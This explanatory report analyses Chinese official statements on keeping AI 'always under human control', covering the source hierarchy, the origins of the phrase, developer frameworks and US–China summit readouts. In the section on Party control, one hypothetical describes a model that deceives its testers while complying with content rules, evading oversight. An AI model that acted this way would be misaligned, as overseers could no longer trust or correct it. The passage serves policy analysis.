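# What China says officially about working with the United States to keep AI under human control

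## Who speaks for China on AI, and how should its statements be read?

China's leaders say that China and the United States share a responsibility to keep artificial intelligence (AI) under human control. Speaking beside President Donald Trump at the White House on September 24, 2026, President Xi Jinping said that "we" have "both the capability and responsibility" to manage AI for good and to make sure that its development is "always under human control." The English wording comes from *'Under human control'* (2026) in The Business Times, a Singapore newspaper, which reported that this was the first time the two leaders had jointly addressed warnings that AI could threaten humanity.

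Chinese officials and state media talk about AI a great deal, and much of what they say commits nobody to anything. How far a statement is a commitment depends on which official channel published it, how it was worded in Chinese, and whether the same words also appear in documents that Chinese officials have to obey. A newspaper quotation leaves these details out.

### Whose words count for most

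Specialists rank Chinese statements by the position of the person or body behind them. *China's Forbearance Has Limits* (Godwin and Miller 2013) describes this ranking in detail. It covers how Beijing signals that it may use military force, not AI, but the ranking reflects how the Communist Party and the state are organized and should hold for most topics. Xi ranks highest, as both the Party's general secretary and the country's president. The other members of the Politburo Standing Committee (the Party's innermost leadership) and the premier come next, followed by ordinary Politburo members and ministers. Among institutional statements, one made in the name of the Chinese government outranks a "Foreign Ministry statement," which outranks what the ministry's spokesperson tells reporters at a routine briefing.

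The same rule of rank puts Commerce Ministry spokespeople roughly level with the Foreign Ministry's. An ambassador answers to the Foreign Ministry and so ranks below the minister. For AI the order comes out roughly like this:

| Kind of statement | Example | How to weigh it |
|---|---|---|
| Xi's speeches and official accounts of his meetings | Keynote speech in Shanghai, July 2026 | The best evidence of what China wants other governments to hear |
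| Party and State Council (cabinet) documents | The State Council's "AI+" plan of 2025 | The best evidence of what Chinese officials must carry out |
| Ministers | Foreign Minister Wang Yi's explanations after summits | Authoritative, and more so for Wang Yi, who also sits on the Politburo |
| Foreign and Commerce Ministry spokespeople | Answers at press briefings | The official line of the day |
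| The ambassador in Washington | Speeches and interviews for Americans | The ministry's line, fitted to a US audience |
| State media commentary | Newspaper opinion articles | Mostly not authoritative, with exceptions at *People's Daily* |

Which of the top two rows matters more depends on the question. Howard Wang (2025), in *Political Discourse, Debate, and Decisionmaking in the Chinese Communist Party*, found that Party leaders give the greatest policymaking authority to documents they have approved collectively, such as five-year plans and the reports of Party Congresses. A Party Congress report takes about a year to draft and draws several thousand suggested revisions. A leader can state a new position long before a Congress report adopts it. In 1978 Deng Xiaoping led the Party's public break with Mao Zedong's view that the age was one of "war and revolution," and a Party communiqué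 declared "peace and development" the theme of the times. Other leaders continued to dispute this, and the phrase did not appear in a Party Congress report until 1987.

State media cause the most confusion abroad. According to Godwin and Miller, *People's Daily* is the only paper that speaks for the Party's Central Committee, and it does so only in its editorials and "commentator articles." Signed articles in the paper do not carry that authority, and neither does commentary from Xinhua, the state news agency, unless Xinhua marks it as authorized. Foreign reporters have often ignored the distinction. The China Project's *Who speaks for the Chinese government?* (2017) cites a Guardian headline about China planning to take Taiwan by force that was based on an editorial in *Global Times*, a mass-market tabloid under *People's Daily*. The guide repeats Miller's judgment that nothing in *Global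 Times* is authoritative in any meaningful sense. The political scientist Jessica Chen Weiss told The China Project that quick commentary of this kind still points to domestic pressure on the government, though she cautioned that the government is allowing the pressure to exist.

Even specialists disagree about how authoritative some sources are. *People's Daily* runs articles on foreign affairs under the pen name Zhong Sheng, which sounds like "voice of China." Wang calls them authoritative, if often alarmist. Michael Swaine, a scholar of Chinese foreign policy, first treated them as "quasi-authoritative" and later as a prominent kind of non-authoritative source.

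The ranking matters when sources of different rank use similar language. In June 2026, three months before Xi spoke of responsibility at the White House, People's Daily Online's *AI for good* (2026) argued that major countries should "shoulder their responsibility" for AI, and accused US companies and politicians of smearing China's AI industry. The wording is close to Xi's, but this is a signed website article based on expert interviews. It is evidence that the theme was in circulation, not that the government had adopted a position.

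### Diplomats and regulators

Most of the Chinese officials who talk to foreigners about AI don't regulate it at home. Sheehan mapped the agencies after the May 2026 Beijing summit in *Who should the U.S. Talk to in China on AI?*, and warned that outsiders can only partly see their disputes over authority.

The Foreign Ministry leads on international AI governance. Its Department of Arms Control coordinates this work, and the department's head holds the title of coordinator for AI affairs. The department's web page, *Artificial Intelligence Issues*, lists seven official documents, from a 2022 position paper on AI ethics to a 2025 plan for international cooperation. They include a 2025 paper on military AI and China's October 2023 statement of principles for governing AI internationally, the Global AI Governance Initiative. Economic channels also matter, since the Commerce Ministry deals with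 export controls. Vice Premier He Lifeng runs trade talks with US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and Sheehan sees him as Bessent's most logical counterpart on AI as well.

The main domestic regulator is the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which has written and enforced most of the binding rules, including those on recommendation algorithms, deepfakes and generative AI. For years it focused mainly on "content security," meaning the risk that AI might produce or spread politically unwelcome material. Over roughly the past two years it has also addressed AI-enabled cyberattacks and the risks of AI agents. The National Development and Reform Commission, the economic planning agency, coordinates AI policy among the ministries. The leadership gave it this role after ChatGPT appeared but never announced it. The industry and science ministries handle industrial standards and long-range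 scientific advice.

Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* concludes that the Foreign Ministry can frame principles but lacks the technical capacity, rank and budget to direct the agencies that manage AI in China, let alone the military. (It finds a similar gap between expertise and authority in Washington.) A Foreign Ministry text about human control is therefore good evidence of China's diplomatic position but weak evidence of what a Chinese AI company has to do. Evidence of a company's obligations has to come from a CAC rule or a technical standard that regulators enforce.

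### Readouts

Most of what the public knows about talks between the two presidents comes from readouts, the summaries each government publishes to present its own side. Neither government needs the other's approval for its readout. The Chinese Foreign Ministry's *President Xi Jinping Holds Talks with U.S. President Donald J. Trump* (2026), the Chinese readout of the September talks, is typical. It covers what Xi "pointed out" and "stressed" on the relationship, trade, AI and Taiwan before turning to Trump, who begins by praising the visit.

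Each government emphasizes the parts of a meeting that serve it, so their readouts can differ widely. Brookings' *What Beijing got from the Trump-Xi summit* records Jonathan Czin saying that the two readouts of the May 2026 Beijing summit reminded him of a Chinese saying about a chicken talking to a duck. In *China and the U.S. Agreed to 'Strategic Stability' in Beijing*, Zongyuan Zoe Liu notes that Xi called Taiwan the most important issue between the countries, while the White House fact sheet didn't mention it. Liu also notes that the White House listed aircraft and farm sales, while Beijing focused on how the two powers should treat each other. Only China mentioned a US promise to limit tariffs, according to Michigan Public's *The aftermath of Trump-Xi summit* (2026). Beijing also announced a new government dialogue on AI as a formal result of the summit, but Washington had still issued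 no matching statement weeks later, according to the Asia Society account.

A gap like that shows that one side chose not to publicize a point, not that the other made it up. The likely reasons for leaving it out (domestic critics, allies, a wish to keep bargaining) are often more informative than the text. Shared wording does not prove agreement either. Both governments used the phrase "constructive relationship of strategic stability" in May, and The Asia Group's *Washington and Beijing Produce Divergent Readouts on Trump-Xi Summit* took this as a sign that the Trump administration was absorbing Xi's framing. Liu is more cautious. She argues that in Washington the term often implies reducing risk between rivals, while in Beijing it also means respecting China's "core interests," above all Taiwan.

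Godwin and Miller advise care with any leader's remark that comes through foreign media, because Beijing has not checked the translation. Bell (2022), in *'Translators and traitors'*, also warned that the Foreign Ministry's own translations vary in quality and often rest on edited paraphrase. English accounts of the September talks, for example, differ. The ministry's version, "AI must be kept under human control," states a general rule without naming who is responsible. In Xinhua's *Xi says China, U.S. have more reasons to cooperate than compete* (2026), "the two sides should maintain human control" over the technology, which makes it a duty of both countries. Anyone basing an argument on that difference needs to check the Chinese text first.

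### Set phrases

Chinese officials repeat set phrases, called *tifa*, so often that outsiders find it tedious. Each phrase sums up a decision the leadership has reached in private, and officials repeat it word for word to show that they accept the decision. Party leaders hold that rephrasing a *tifa* alters the judgment behind it, so a change in wording can signal a change in policy. In Wang's example from economic policy, the Party assigned markets a "fundamental role" in allocating resources before 2013 and a "decisive" one after that year's reforms, which signaled that the state should interfere less.

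Suppose, as an invented example, that for three years every Chinese text had said the two countries "should ensure human control of AI," and that the texts then changed to "should explore human control of AI." No official would announce a retreat, but the new wording would be a weaker commitment, because it would promise discussion rather than a result. An analyst would check the Chinese original, in case a translator had simply chosen a different verb, and then watch whether ministers and *People's Daily* adopted the new word. If they kept using the old one, the change might be a slip, or it might reflect disagreement within the leadership.

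Counting words is a poor way to judge the Party's priorities. When the 2022 Party Congress report mentioned "security" 91 times, up from 54 in the previous report, many foreign analysts concluded that security had risen above other priorities. Wang objects that a count within one document reveals little. It matters more where a phrase first appeared, which leaders accepted it, and whether it entered the standing text of major Party documents.

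### The terms in dispute

In Chinese statements, **human control** means that people keep the final say over what AI systems do. The statements rarely define the term further.

**Loss of control** means that an AI system acts in ways its operators did not intend and cannot stop or correct. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Ahead of Beijing* describes it as AI becoming "too autonomous and too capable for humans to reliably oversee and correct." Xi used the term in July 2026 when he called for measures "to forestall loss of control," as quoted in *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a compilation by MIRI, a US nonprofit that works on AI risk.

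**Misuse and abuse**, the phrase used in the Chinese readouts, means harm that people do with AI. For example, a fraudster who clones a voice is misusing a system that works as instructed. Loss of control is a separate danger, as when a system keeps running after its operators order it to stop, even if nobody meant any harm. Chinese texts often mention the two together. In the Chinese Foreign Ministry's English text of the Shanghai speech, one sentence covers both "abuses and malicious use" and human control. But the two dangers need different remedies, and a government can cooperate on one while doing little about the other.

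The civilian question is whether people can supervise AI systems in general, including those that private companies build. The military question is the narrower one of whether a human must make certain decisions about the use of force, above all nuclear force. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, reported a US account that the two sides had reached an understanding in Shenzhen on major military decisions, and noted that neither had explained how it would work. Such an understanding would not apply to civilian AI models.

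Two American terms come up throughout. Export controls are the US rules that limit the sale of advanced chips and related technology to China. "Super intelligence," or SI, has been the Trump administration's name for AI in general since September 2026, including AI that doesn't surpass humans. The White House said that Xi had agreed to the term, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*.

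### Dates of the main meetings

Xi met President Joe Biden at Woodside and Lima, and Trump at the four later summits. Geneva was a meeting of officials.

- Woodside, California: November 15, 2023
- Geneva: May 14, 2024
- Lima: November 16, 2024
- Busan: October 30, 2025
- Beijing: May 14–15, 2026
- Washington: September 24, 2026
- Shenzhen: November 2026

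## Where does "AI always under human control" come from, and what does it mean in Chinese documents?

The Chinese phrase 确保人工智能始终处于人类控制之下, "ensure that artificial intelligence is always under human control," dates back to at least September 2021, when a government ethics committee included it in a set of domestic norms. The Foreign Ministry began using it in diplomacy in October 2023. Xi's first use of the exact words in a major published speech on AI seems to have been in Shanghai on July 17, 2026, ten weeks before he stood beside Trump at the White House.

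For most of those years Chinese leaders preferred an older formula, that AI should be "safe, reliable and controllable" (安全、可靠、可控). "Controllable" doesn't specify who is in control, although the two phrases sound almost interchangeable in English. Chinese officials have applied the word to machines that people can stop, to an industry that the state can steer, and to chips that China can make without foreigners. The newer phrase specifies that humans are in control, but not which humans.

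### From the 2017 plan to the Politburo

The older formula goes back at least to 2017, when the State Council issued a plan to make China the world's main center of AI innovation by 2030. In DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017), by a group of specialists in Chinese technology policy, the planners expect AI to change employment, put pressure on the law, breach privacy, and cause friction between states. They promise to "ensure the safe, reliable, and controllable development of AI." They wanted to control the course of a technology and an industry. They list "autonomous control" with deep learning among AI's new features, and call for China to form "AI security assessment and control capabilities" by 2025. These passages don't mention the danger of a machine resisting its operators.

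In June 2019 a new advisory committee, the National New Generation Artificial Intelligence Governance Specialist Committee, turned the formula into guidance. "Secure and controllable" is one of the eight headings in its *新一代人工智能治理原则* ("Governance Principles for New Generation AI"). The wording was not yet fixed, since the announcement has "safe, controllable and reliable" and the principles have "safe, reliable and controllable." The committee also told everyone involved in AI to avoid misuse, and it forbade abuse and malicious use (滥用、恶用). Xi used the same two terms in Shanghai seven years later.

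The exact phrase about human control comes from the same committee's ethical norms of September 25, 2021, though a minor document may have used it earlier. In the Chinese text, *《新一代人工智能伦理规范》发布* (2021), from China's Ministry of Science and Technology, the phrase appears in Article 3, under the heading "controllable and trustworthy," after a list of rights. People should have full power to make their own decisions, including the right to accept or refuse an AI service and to end an interaction at any time. *Ethical Norms for New Generation Artificial Intelligence Released* (2021), a translation from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), renders the last right as the right to "terminate AI system operations at any time." The article then requires that AI always be under human control. The next clause makes humans the "ultimately responsible entities," so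 they cannot shift the blame to AI.

In that setting the phrase is concrete and concerns an individual dealing with someone else's product. South China Morning Post's *Chinese AI gets ethical guidelines for the first time* linked the norms to Beijing's effort to rein in large technology companies. The drafters probably had internet platforms in mind, since in 2021 these were far more likely than a superhuman machine to hold power that ordinary people lacked.

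Two years later, the Global AI Governance Initiative brought the phrase to foreign governments and changed who bears the duty. In the Chinese text, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *全球人工智能治理倡议*, "research and development entities" should make AI more explainable and predictable, improve the accuracy of their data, and ensure that AI is always under human control. The Initiative leaves out the individual's right to switch a system off. The sentence on human control ends with a call for AI that is auditable, supervisable, traceable and trustworthy, four words that also appear together in a list in the 2021 norms. The overlap suggests that the diplomats took this part of the Initiative from domestic ethics texts rather than writing it for foreigners. The Initiative also keeps the older formula of safety, reliability and controllability, and adds "fairness."

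Readers can easily confuse the phrase with two slogans that usually appear near it. In the Initiative, "people-centered" (以人为本) means that AI should serve humanity's common well-being while protecting public safety and respecting human rights. "AI for good" (智能向善) introduces a passage on obeying international law and keeping AI out of the hands of terrorists and organized criminals. Both slogans are about what AI is for, not whether people could stop a system that no longer served them. An earlier DigiChina *Forum*, on Xi's 2025 remarks to the Politburo, correctly describes a human-centered approach as a long-standing Chinese emphasis, but that emphasis is not evidence of a long-standing worry about loss of control.

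The Initiative then shaped domestic guidance. On September 9, 2024, the cybersecurity standards committee TC260 released the AI Safety Governance Framework. SESEC's *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024), from a European office that follows Chinese standards, says the committee wrote the framework to implement the Initiative. AGORA's *AI Safety Governance Framework v1.0 (TC260)* (2024), a database entry, describes the framework's approach as "people-centered" and says it mainly addresses the private sector.

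Xi was still using the older formula in the spring of 2025. On April 25 he led the Politburo's first study session on AI since 2018. At these regular meetings, the leadership hears an expert lecture and then Xi speaks. According to state media's summary, translated in CSET's *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025), he called for new laws, policies, rules for applications and ethical criteria, as well as systems for technical monitoring, risk warning and emergency response, to ensure AI's "safety, reliability, and controllability." The newsletter AI Safety in China said this language was not new, but described the session itself as a strong sign of the top leadership's attention.

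The exact phrase about human control is absent from that summary, but Xi may still have used it, because such summaries leave things out. For example, at a later session on January 30, 2026, the Politburo studied "future industries." On risks, the summary published the next day, which CSIS's *At the 24th collective study session of the CCP Politburo* (2026) gives in both languages, reports only that Xi asked officials to "guard against related risks." The Party journal *Qiushi* printed the speech itself in its eleventh issue of the year as *前瞻布局和发展未来产业* (Xi 2026), which names the risks: technology out of control (技术失控), breakdowns of ethics, and abuse of data. Xi had therefore raised loss of control with the leadership months before the public could read about it. He adopted the phrase about human control in public in July 2026, but it is unknown when he began to use it in private.

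### The Shanghai speech

Xi gave the opening keynote at the World AI Conference, an annual event in Shanghai that he had not attended in person before. Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies, writing in DigiChina's *Forum*, ranked the speech among his most significant public statements on AI. It is also available in full, unlike his 2025 remarks to the Politburo. The official English version, *Full text* (Xi, 2026), differs in important places from the Chinese version, *携手构建公正合理的全球人工智能治理体系* (Xi, 2026).

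He began with the 1956 Dartmouth workshop, where American researchers proposed the idea of artificial intelligence, and compared AI with the steam engine, electricity and the internet. He then put four questions to his audience. How should people get along with thinking machines? How can they stay secure when algorithms take part in decisions? How can governance keep pace with the ethical problems? And how can everyone benefit while the gap between countries widens? His answer came as four "observations":

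- Countries should encourage open-source AI, share research, and use AI to upgrade old industries and build new ones.
- They should strengthen their awareness of risk and make sure that AI is "secure and controllable."
- They should protect the diversity of civilizations, so that AI does not wear away the cultures of individual countries, and shape AI's values by those that humanity has in common.
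- They should improve global governance through the United Nations, agree on rules and technical standards, and help developing countries catch up.

Xi spoke about control in his second observation, which he opened by saying that AI should be "a trusted tool for humanity." He then named four systems that countries need: laws and regulations, technical monitoring, risk warning, and emergency response. Their purpose is to prevent abuse and malicious use and to keep AI always under human control. Xi did not explain how the four fit together, but the order suggests a sequence in which laws set out what developers and users must do, monitoring detects a system that has begun to misbehave, a warning reaches the people who need to know, and an emergency team contains the damage.

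None of the four systems was new. The April 2025 summary lists monitoring, warning and response in the same order and puts laws in a separate list. The 2021 norms already call for risk monitoring, an early-warning mechanism and emergency preparations. In Shanghai, Xi merged the lists and recommended the result to every country. He coupled this appeal for human control with a complaint about how other governments restrict the technology, saying in the same paragraph that countries should jointly oppose "overstretching the national security concept" in AI.

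The word "trusted" (可信) in "trusted tool" had also appeared beside "controllable" in the heading of the 2021 article. A tool has no purposes of its own, so the image is a kind of answer to Xi's opening question about machines that think. Two days later, the Xinhua commentary *强化风险意识 确保安全可控* (Wei, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) defined "trusted" as safe, reliable and controllable, which linked the new image to the old formula. It said the aim was not to shackle AI. It mentioned technology getting out of control, but the harms it described in detail were biased algorithms, information bubbles and the abuse of data. A commentary of this kind has little authority, but it shows that state journalists gave a Chinese audience a broad explanation of human control.

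Xi's horse appears later, in a passage on China's own record. In Chinese it is a *qianlima*, a legendary horse that can cover a thousand *li* (about 500 kilometers) in a day, and Xi wanted it to run both fast and steadily. The official English calls it a "fine steed" that gallops "with both speed and stability." The image gives speed as much weight as stability, and the Chinese text makes that balance explicit at the start of the same paragraph, where China "always gives equal weight to development and security" (始终坚持发展和安全并重). In the English version, China instead places "great emphasis on safety and security," so a reader of the English alone could easily conclude that Xi had put safety first.

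Other differences are similar. In English, countries should "put in place" the four systems, but the Chinese verb (推动构建) is closer to "promote the building of," which commits governments to less. Near the end of the English version, Xi asks for precise and effective oversight and for measures "to forestall loss of control." In the Chinese, he says that the faster AI advances, the more promptly governments must improve those measures and the more exactly they must judge how strict to be. The word for strictness here (尺度) means a yardstick, and regulators can be too strict as well as too lenient, so the Chinese version is more wary of over-regulation than the English.

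Xi spoke of AI that is always under human control when he addressed all countries, but went back to "safe, reliable and controllable" when he described the laws and ethical rules that China is improving at home. This may be just habit, since the domestic passage repeats much of his 2025 wording, but it makes the speech alone weak evidence of a new standard for Chinese developers.

Official sources repeated the phrase as they would a set phrase. State television put it in the headline of a video item that evening, CCTV News' *独家视频丨习近平：确保人工智能始终处于人类控制之下* (2026). The summary by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *President Xi Jinping Attends the Opening Ceremony* (2026), kept it but left out the trusted tool, the horse and the words about loss of control. The chair's statement from the conference repeats it character for character.

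How much Xi's thinking had changed is less clear. Arcesati called the speech Xi's first known mention of loss of control as a risk specific to AI. Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group, another contributor to the DigiChina forum, said Chinese leaders used to leave AI safety to the end of their remarks or mention it dutifully among other topics. Lu linked the change to the progress of Chinese companies, because the dangers of the most advanced systems had seemed remote when those companies' models lagged. Lu left open whether the shift was strategic or opportunistic.

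Xi also distinguished between "inherent and secondary risks" (内生和衍生风险), meaning dangers inside the technology and dangers that follow from it. Arcesati thought this could reflect concern about flaws in the design of models, but it was not clear to her that China's leaders worry about alignment, the problem of getting an AI system's goals to match what people want. The commentary by Wei and colleagues supports her caution, because its examples of these risks are technology ethics, data security and regulatory systems rather than flaws in a model's design. Arcesati also drew attention to an essay published in the Party's leading theoretical journal the day before the speech. Judging by the essay, the Party is leaning toward a broad idea of human control that includes preserving people's own judgment and power. A society could lose that kind of control by depending on machines, even if every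 system followed its orders.

### Control by whom, and over what?

The plainest meaning, and the one foreign readers usually assume, is that people control machines. The right to stop a system at any time, in the 2021 norms, clearly has this meaning, as does Xi's call "to forestall loss of control". But *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025), from CISS, a security research center at Tsinghua University, reports that Chinese literature has no established definition of loss of control for AI. Writers generally treat it as the opposite of control, which means keeping a thing within bounds and requires people to assess it accurately and correct its course.

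The glossary's definition of the term covers two problems. A system may stop working according to its rules or to people's wishes, and people may lose the ability to manage it. Either can happen without the other. A chatbot that invents answers has only the first problem if its operator can shut it down in a second. Trading software can follow its instructions exactly and still have the second, because it acts too fast for anyone to step in. A government that promises to prevent loss of control could mean either problem, and each would require different engineering.

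State control over developers and content is separate from human control over AI, and China's leaders have pursued it for longer and more forcefully. At the April 2025 session Xi told the Politburo to "firmly grasp the initiative in AI development and governance," meaning that the Party should hold it. In November 2025 the Politburo held a session on governing the internet. CSET's *At the 23rd Collective Study Session of the Chinese Communist Party* (2025) notes that Xi's remarks showed continuing worry about control over online discussion, and that he seemed to regard AI as more of a help to the Party there than a threat. In January 2026 he warned the Politburo about technology getting out of control. This is consistent with his November remarks, which were about the Party's control over what people say rather than whether anyone controls the technology.

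The Chinese phrase for the country's control over its own supply chain, *zizhu kekong* (自主可控), contains the same word for "controllable." Translators often render it as "autonomous and controllable," which English readers can mistake for a description of AI's behavior when it refers to China's autonomy. In the Chinese summary of the April 2025 session, as printed by Guizhou Daily (2025), Xi asks for breakthroughs in high-end chips and basic software and for AI hardware and software that are *zizhu kekong*, meaning that foreigners cannot cut off the supply. Three paragraphs later he asks for AI that is "safe, reliable and controllable." Counting every "controllable" in that text would therefore mix an industrial policy aimed at US export controls with a policy on safety.

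Context usually shows which meaning applies. In sentences about chips, operating systems or core technologies, control means independence from foreign suppliers. In sentences about content, data or the conduct of companies, the controller is normally a government agency. Phrases containing "human" or "humanity", and the noun "loss of control" (失控), mostly concern people's control over machines. An exception is China's 2025 safety framework, which also warns of "loss of control over knowledge and capabilities" for nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons. The danger there is misuse, since terrorists could learn from an AI system that does exactly what they ask.

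Keeping AI under human control overlaps with keeping it under Party control, but the two aims differ in practice. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) lists among the Party's fears that AI could escape "human—and therefore the party's—control." The Party could not stop a system that no operator can stop, so it has its own reasons to want an off switch. But a model that obeys its user perfectly, even when asked to write banned political satire, is under human control and still violates content rules. A more dangerous model would refuse every banned topic but deceive the engineers who test it. That model is not under human control, yet a regulator who checks only for forbidden content would pass it.

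The ambiguity already makes Chinese policy harder for outsiders to interpret. In July 2026 the press reported that China might restrict access to some of its open-source models, which anyone can download and run. Arcesati could not tell whether the discussion came from real concern about alignment or from fear of leaking technology and know-how.

### What developers have to do

China's fullest official treatment of loss of control is the second version of the safety framework. TC260 and the national computer emergency response center, which both answer to the CAC, the internet regulator, released it on September 15, 2025. In *AI Guideline for Global Collaboration, Risk Management*, published in the official *Science and Technology Daily*, Lin (2025) wrote that the government drafted the framework with research organizations and leading companies. Sheehan and Singer found Alibaba and Huawei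 in the framework's acknowledgments.

An appendix on trustworthy AI first addresses loss of control. It says developers should build human control into the critical stages of an AI system so that "humans retain the final decision-making authority." For extreme situations, it suggests "circuit breakers and one-click control." A circuit breaker automatically cuts a system off once it crosses a set limit, and one-click control presumably lets a person do the same by hand. Hong Yanqing, a professor at the Beijing Institute of Technology who wrote one of the expert explainers of the framework, considered this attention to extreme risks one of the framework's most important updates. According to Hong, it brought existential dangers, including AI that evolves uncontrollable behavior, into policy.

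The framework is not binding. Sheehan and Singer compare it to the voluntary AI risk framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, but they expect China to turn its version into binding standards much faster. They have some evidence for this. Four months after the 2024 framework, TC260 circulated a draft list of the technical standards needed to carry it out, and standards for labeling AI-generated content had taken effect by October 2025. Ten days after releasing the second version, TC260 invited organizations to help write a standard for grading risks.

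That grading system could turn advice into an obligation. SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* (2025) lists finer risk categories and graded governance as the main changes from the 2024 text. The grade depends on how intelligent a system is, what people use it for and how widely they use it. The same model would presumably rank low as a museum guide and high as part of a power grid. The drafters want each sector's regulators to adapt the grades to their own field, and an energy regulator could then require human approval for high-risk systems. The grades remain a recommendation until a regulator makes such a rule.

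The most direct evidence that the framework matters at home is that China launched it during a domestic cybersecurity week. The following week at the United Nations, Chinese diplomats presented a different, vaguer initiative on spreading AI through the economy. Sheehan and Singer conclude that the framework is mainly a roadmap for China's own bureaucracy. But they doubt that the Party will treat the nearly thirty risks it covers equally, since control over politically sensitive content has driven the binding rules so far.

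The main texts divide as follows:

| Text | Does it bind developers? | What it contains on control |
|---|---|---|
| Ethical norms (2021) | No; CSET found no means of enforcement and no penalties | A right to stop AI systems; monitoring and emergency preparations |
| AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 (2025) | No; it guides later standards and rules | A final human say, circuit breakers, one-click control |
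| Standards for labeling AI-generated content | Yes; in force since 2025 | Labels that identify AI-generated material |
| Rules on deepfakes and generative AI | Yes | Mainly control of content |
| Amended Cybersecurity Law | Yes, as law | A place for AI in national cybersecurity law |
| Trial measures on AI ethics reviews (2026) | Yes | Review of risks to human life and to the Party-led order, in the draft version |

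The amended Cybersecurity Law has the highest legal standing of these. According to Wei and colleagues, it brings AI into China's legal system for cybersecurity. They cite it, along with the special rules for deepfakes and generative AI, as proof that China is acting on Xi's phrase, but they don't identify any duty in it to ensure that a model can be stopped. The law gives regulators a stronger legal basis for later rules, but developers cannot comply with "human control" until someone specifies what they must build or test.

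The trial measures on ethics reviews come closer to a practical requirement. The draft, translated in CSET's *(Trial) Measures for Artificial Intelligence Technology Ethics Management Services*, requires companies, universities and others that create AI systems to set up a review committee or hire an outside one. In a single review, the committee has to confirm that the technology does not endanger human lives or undermine the social order led by the Communist Party. How seriously the committee takes an uncontrollable system will depend on its members. China issued a final trial version in April 2026.

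So far, only advisory texts cover emergency response, the last of Xi's four systems. Article 17 of the Ministry of Science and Technology's 2021 norms asks suppliers to study emergency mechanisms and plans for compensating losses, to monitor their systems, and to be ready to help others intervene lawfully when something goes wrong. The circuit breakers in the 2025 text add a technical way to intervene. Neither text requires companies to rehearse a shutdown.

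Chinese experts close to the government admit that the tools for AI safety are immature. CAICT's *人工智能安全治理研究报告* (2026) describes defenses for AI safety as still exploratory, testing as increasingly difficult, and traditional management methods as a poor fit for AI. CAICT is a state research institute, and its Yu Xiaohui lectured the Politburo on future industries in January 2026. Sheehan and Singer judged in 2025 that China's system for evaluating frontier-model risks lagged behind that of the United States, and that Beijing still gave development more weight than risk in both words and practice. After the Shanghai speech, Lu similarly judged that China concentrates on the safety of applications and places only modest requirements on the underlying models.

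The gap between the phrase and the rules is widest for open-source models. Xi's first observation in Shanghai was a call for more open source, which Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China took as a sign that China was not ready to give it up. But a circuit breaker works only if the person who wants to use it runs the system. Once a developer has released a model for download, it cannot switch off the copies, so it can hold the model back only before release. The framework acknowledges that open models make it "easier for criminals to train 'malicious models,'" and that defects in a base model can spread to everything that others build on it. It proposes better assessment of how flaws spread, a remedy that Sheehan and Singer found unsatisfying. Schaefer expects regulators to respond to Xi's speech with more testing of capabilities before release and stricter limits on what Chinese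 companies may release at all.

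## What has Xi Jinping told US presidents about AI?

On September 24, 2026, Xi told a US president for the first time that AI in general must stay under human control, according to the Chinese readouts. He had already discussed AI twice with Joe Biden and at least twice with Donald Trump. China's Foreign Ministry had described those earlier discussions mostly in terms of cooperation and said little about danger.

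The readouts of the six leaders' meetings give, in roughly this order, what Xi said, what the US president said, and what the two agreed. When the ministry puts a sentence about AI in the last part, it is claiming that the US president agreed to it. A sentence in Xi's part shows only what China wanted on record as his view.

### From Woodside to Busan

At Woodside in November 2023, Xi proposed five "pillars" for the relationship and brought up AI under the third, cooperation. According to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' readout, *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Joe Biden* (2023), he described climate change and AI as "emerging areas" of common interest, alongside older ones such as trade and agriculture. Biden also named AI as a field for closer cooperation, and the two presidents agreed to hold government talks on it. The ministry did not mention AI's risks or control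 in the readout, although China had called for human control in its Global AI Governance Initiative only weeks earlier.

A year later, in Lima, Xi again grouped AI with climate change, this time among the "global challenges" that the two countries had to handle together. Calling AI a challenge rather than a common interest implies that it could go badly, and this is the first hint of risk in these accounts of what Xi told a US president about AI. The joint part of the ministry's *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Joe Biden in Lima* (2024) is warmer. In it, the presidents call their dialogue on AI candid and constructive, note that each country co-sponsored the other's UN resolution on AI, and support "AI for good for all." They also stress human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons.

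About three and a half hours later, according to the ministry's timestamps, its spokesperson published a second account with stronger language. *An Overview of the Meeting Between Chinese and US Presidents in Lima* (2024) says the presidents also affirmed the need "to deal with risks of AI systems" and "make AI safer," and called for prudence in developing military AI. This second account is the lower-ranking document, and the drafters may have left the stronger language out of the first only to keep it short.

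The US account suggests that brevity was not the only reason for the choice of words. Both governments listed the fields in which they had made progress since Woodside, and the lists are nearly the same. But where the Chinese list has "AI," the White House readout, archived by the American Presidency Project, has "artificial intelligence-related risks." Washington described the cooperation as being about the dangers of AI, while Beijing, in its main text, did not specify which aspect of AI it covered.

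AI at first got less attention under Trump. At Busan in October 2025, Xi spoke mostly about trade and China's economy. The ministry's *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Donald J. Trump in Busan* (2025) lists AI as one of five areas with "good potential" for joint work, alongside money laundering and infectious diseases. Its account of Trump's remarks doesn't mention AI, and neither does its sentence on what the presidents agreed, which names trade and energy.

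### No AI in the May 2026 readouts

The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' readout of the Beijing talks on May 14, 2026, doesn't mention AI. In it, Xi says the two countries should expand exchanges in trade, health, agriculture, tourism, people-to-people ties and law enforcement. AI is also absent from *President Xi Jinping Holds a Private Meeting* (2026), the ministry's account of the leaders' conversation the next morning at Zhongnanhai, the leadership compound.

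The newsletter Geopolitechs made its own translation of the Chinese readout. Its *Trump-Xi Summit Day One* (2026) has no sentence about AI either, in the readout or in the two leaders' opening remarks, so the official English translation did not leave one out. Late on May 15 the ministry published *Briefing by Foreign Minister Wang Yi on China-U.S. Summit and Common Understandings* (2026), in which Wang answers seven questions on matters ranging from student exchanges to the Strait of Hormuz but doesn't mention AI.

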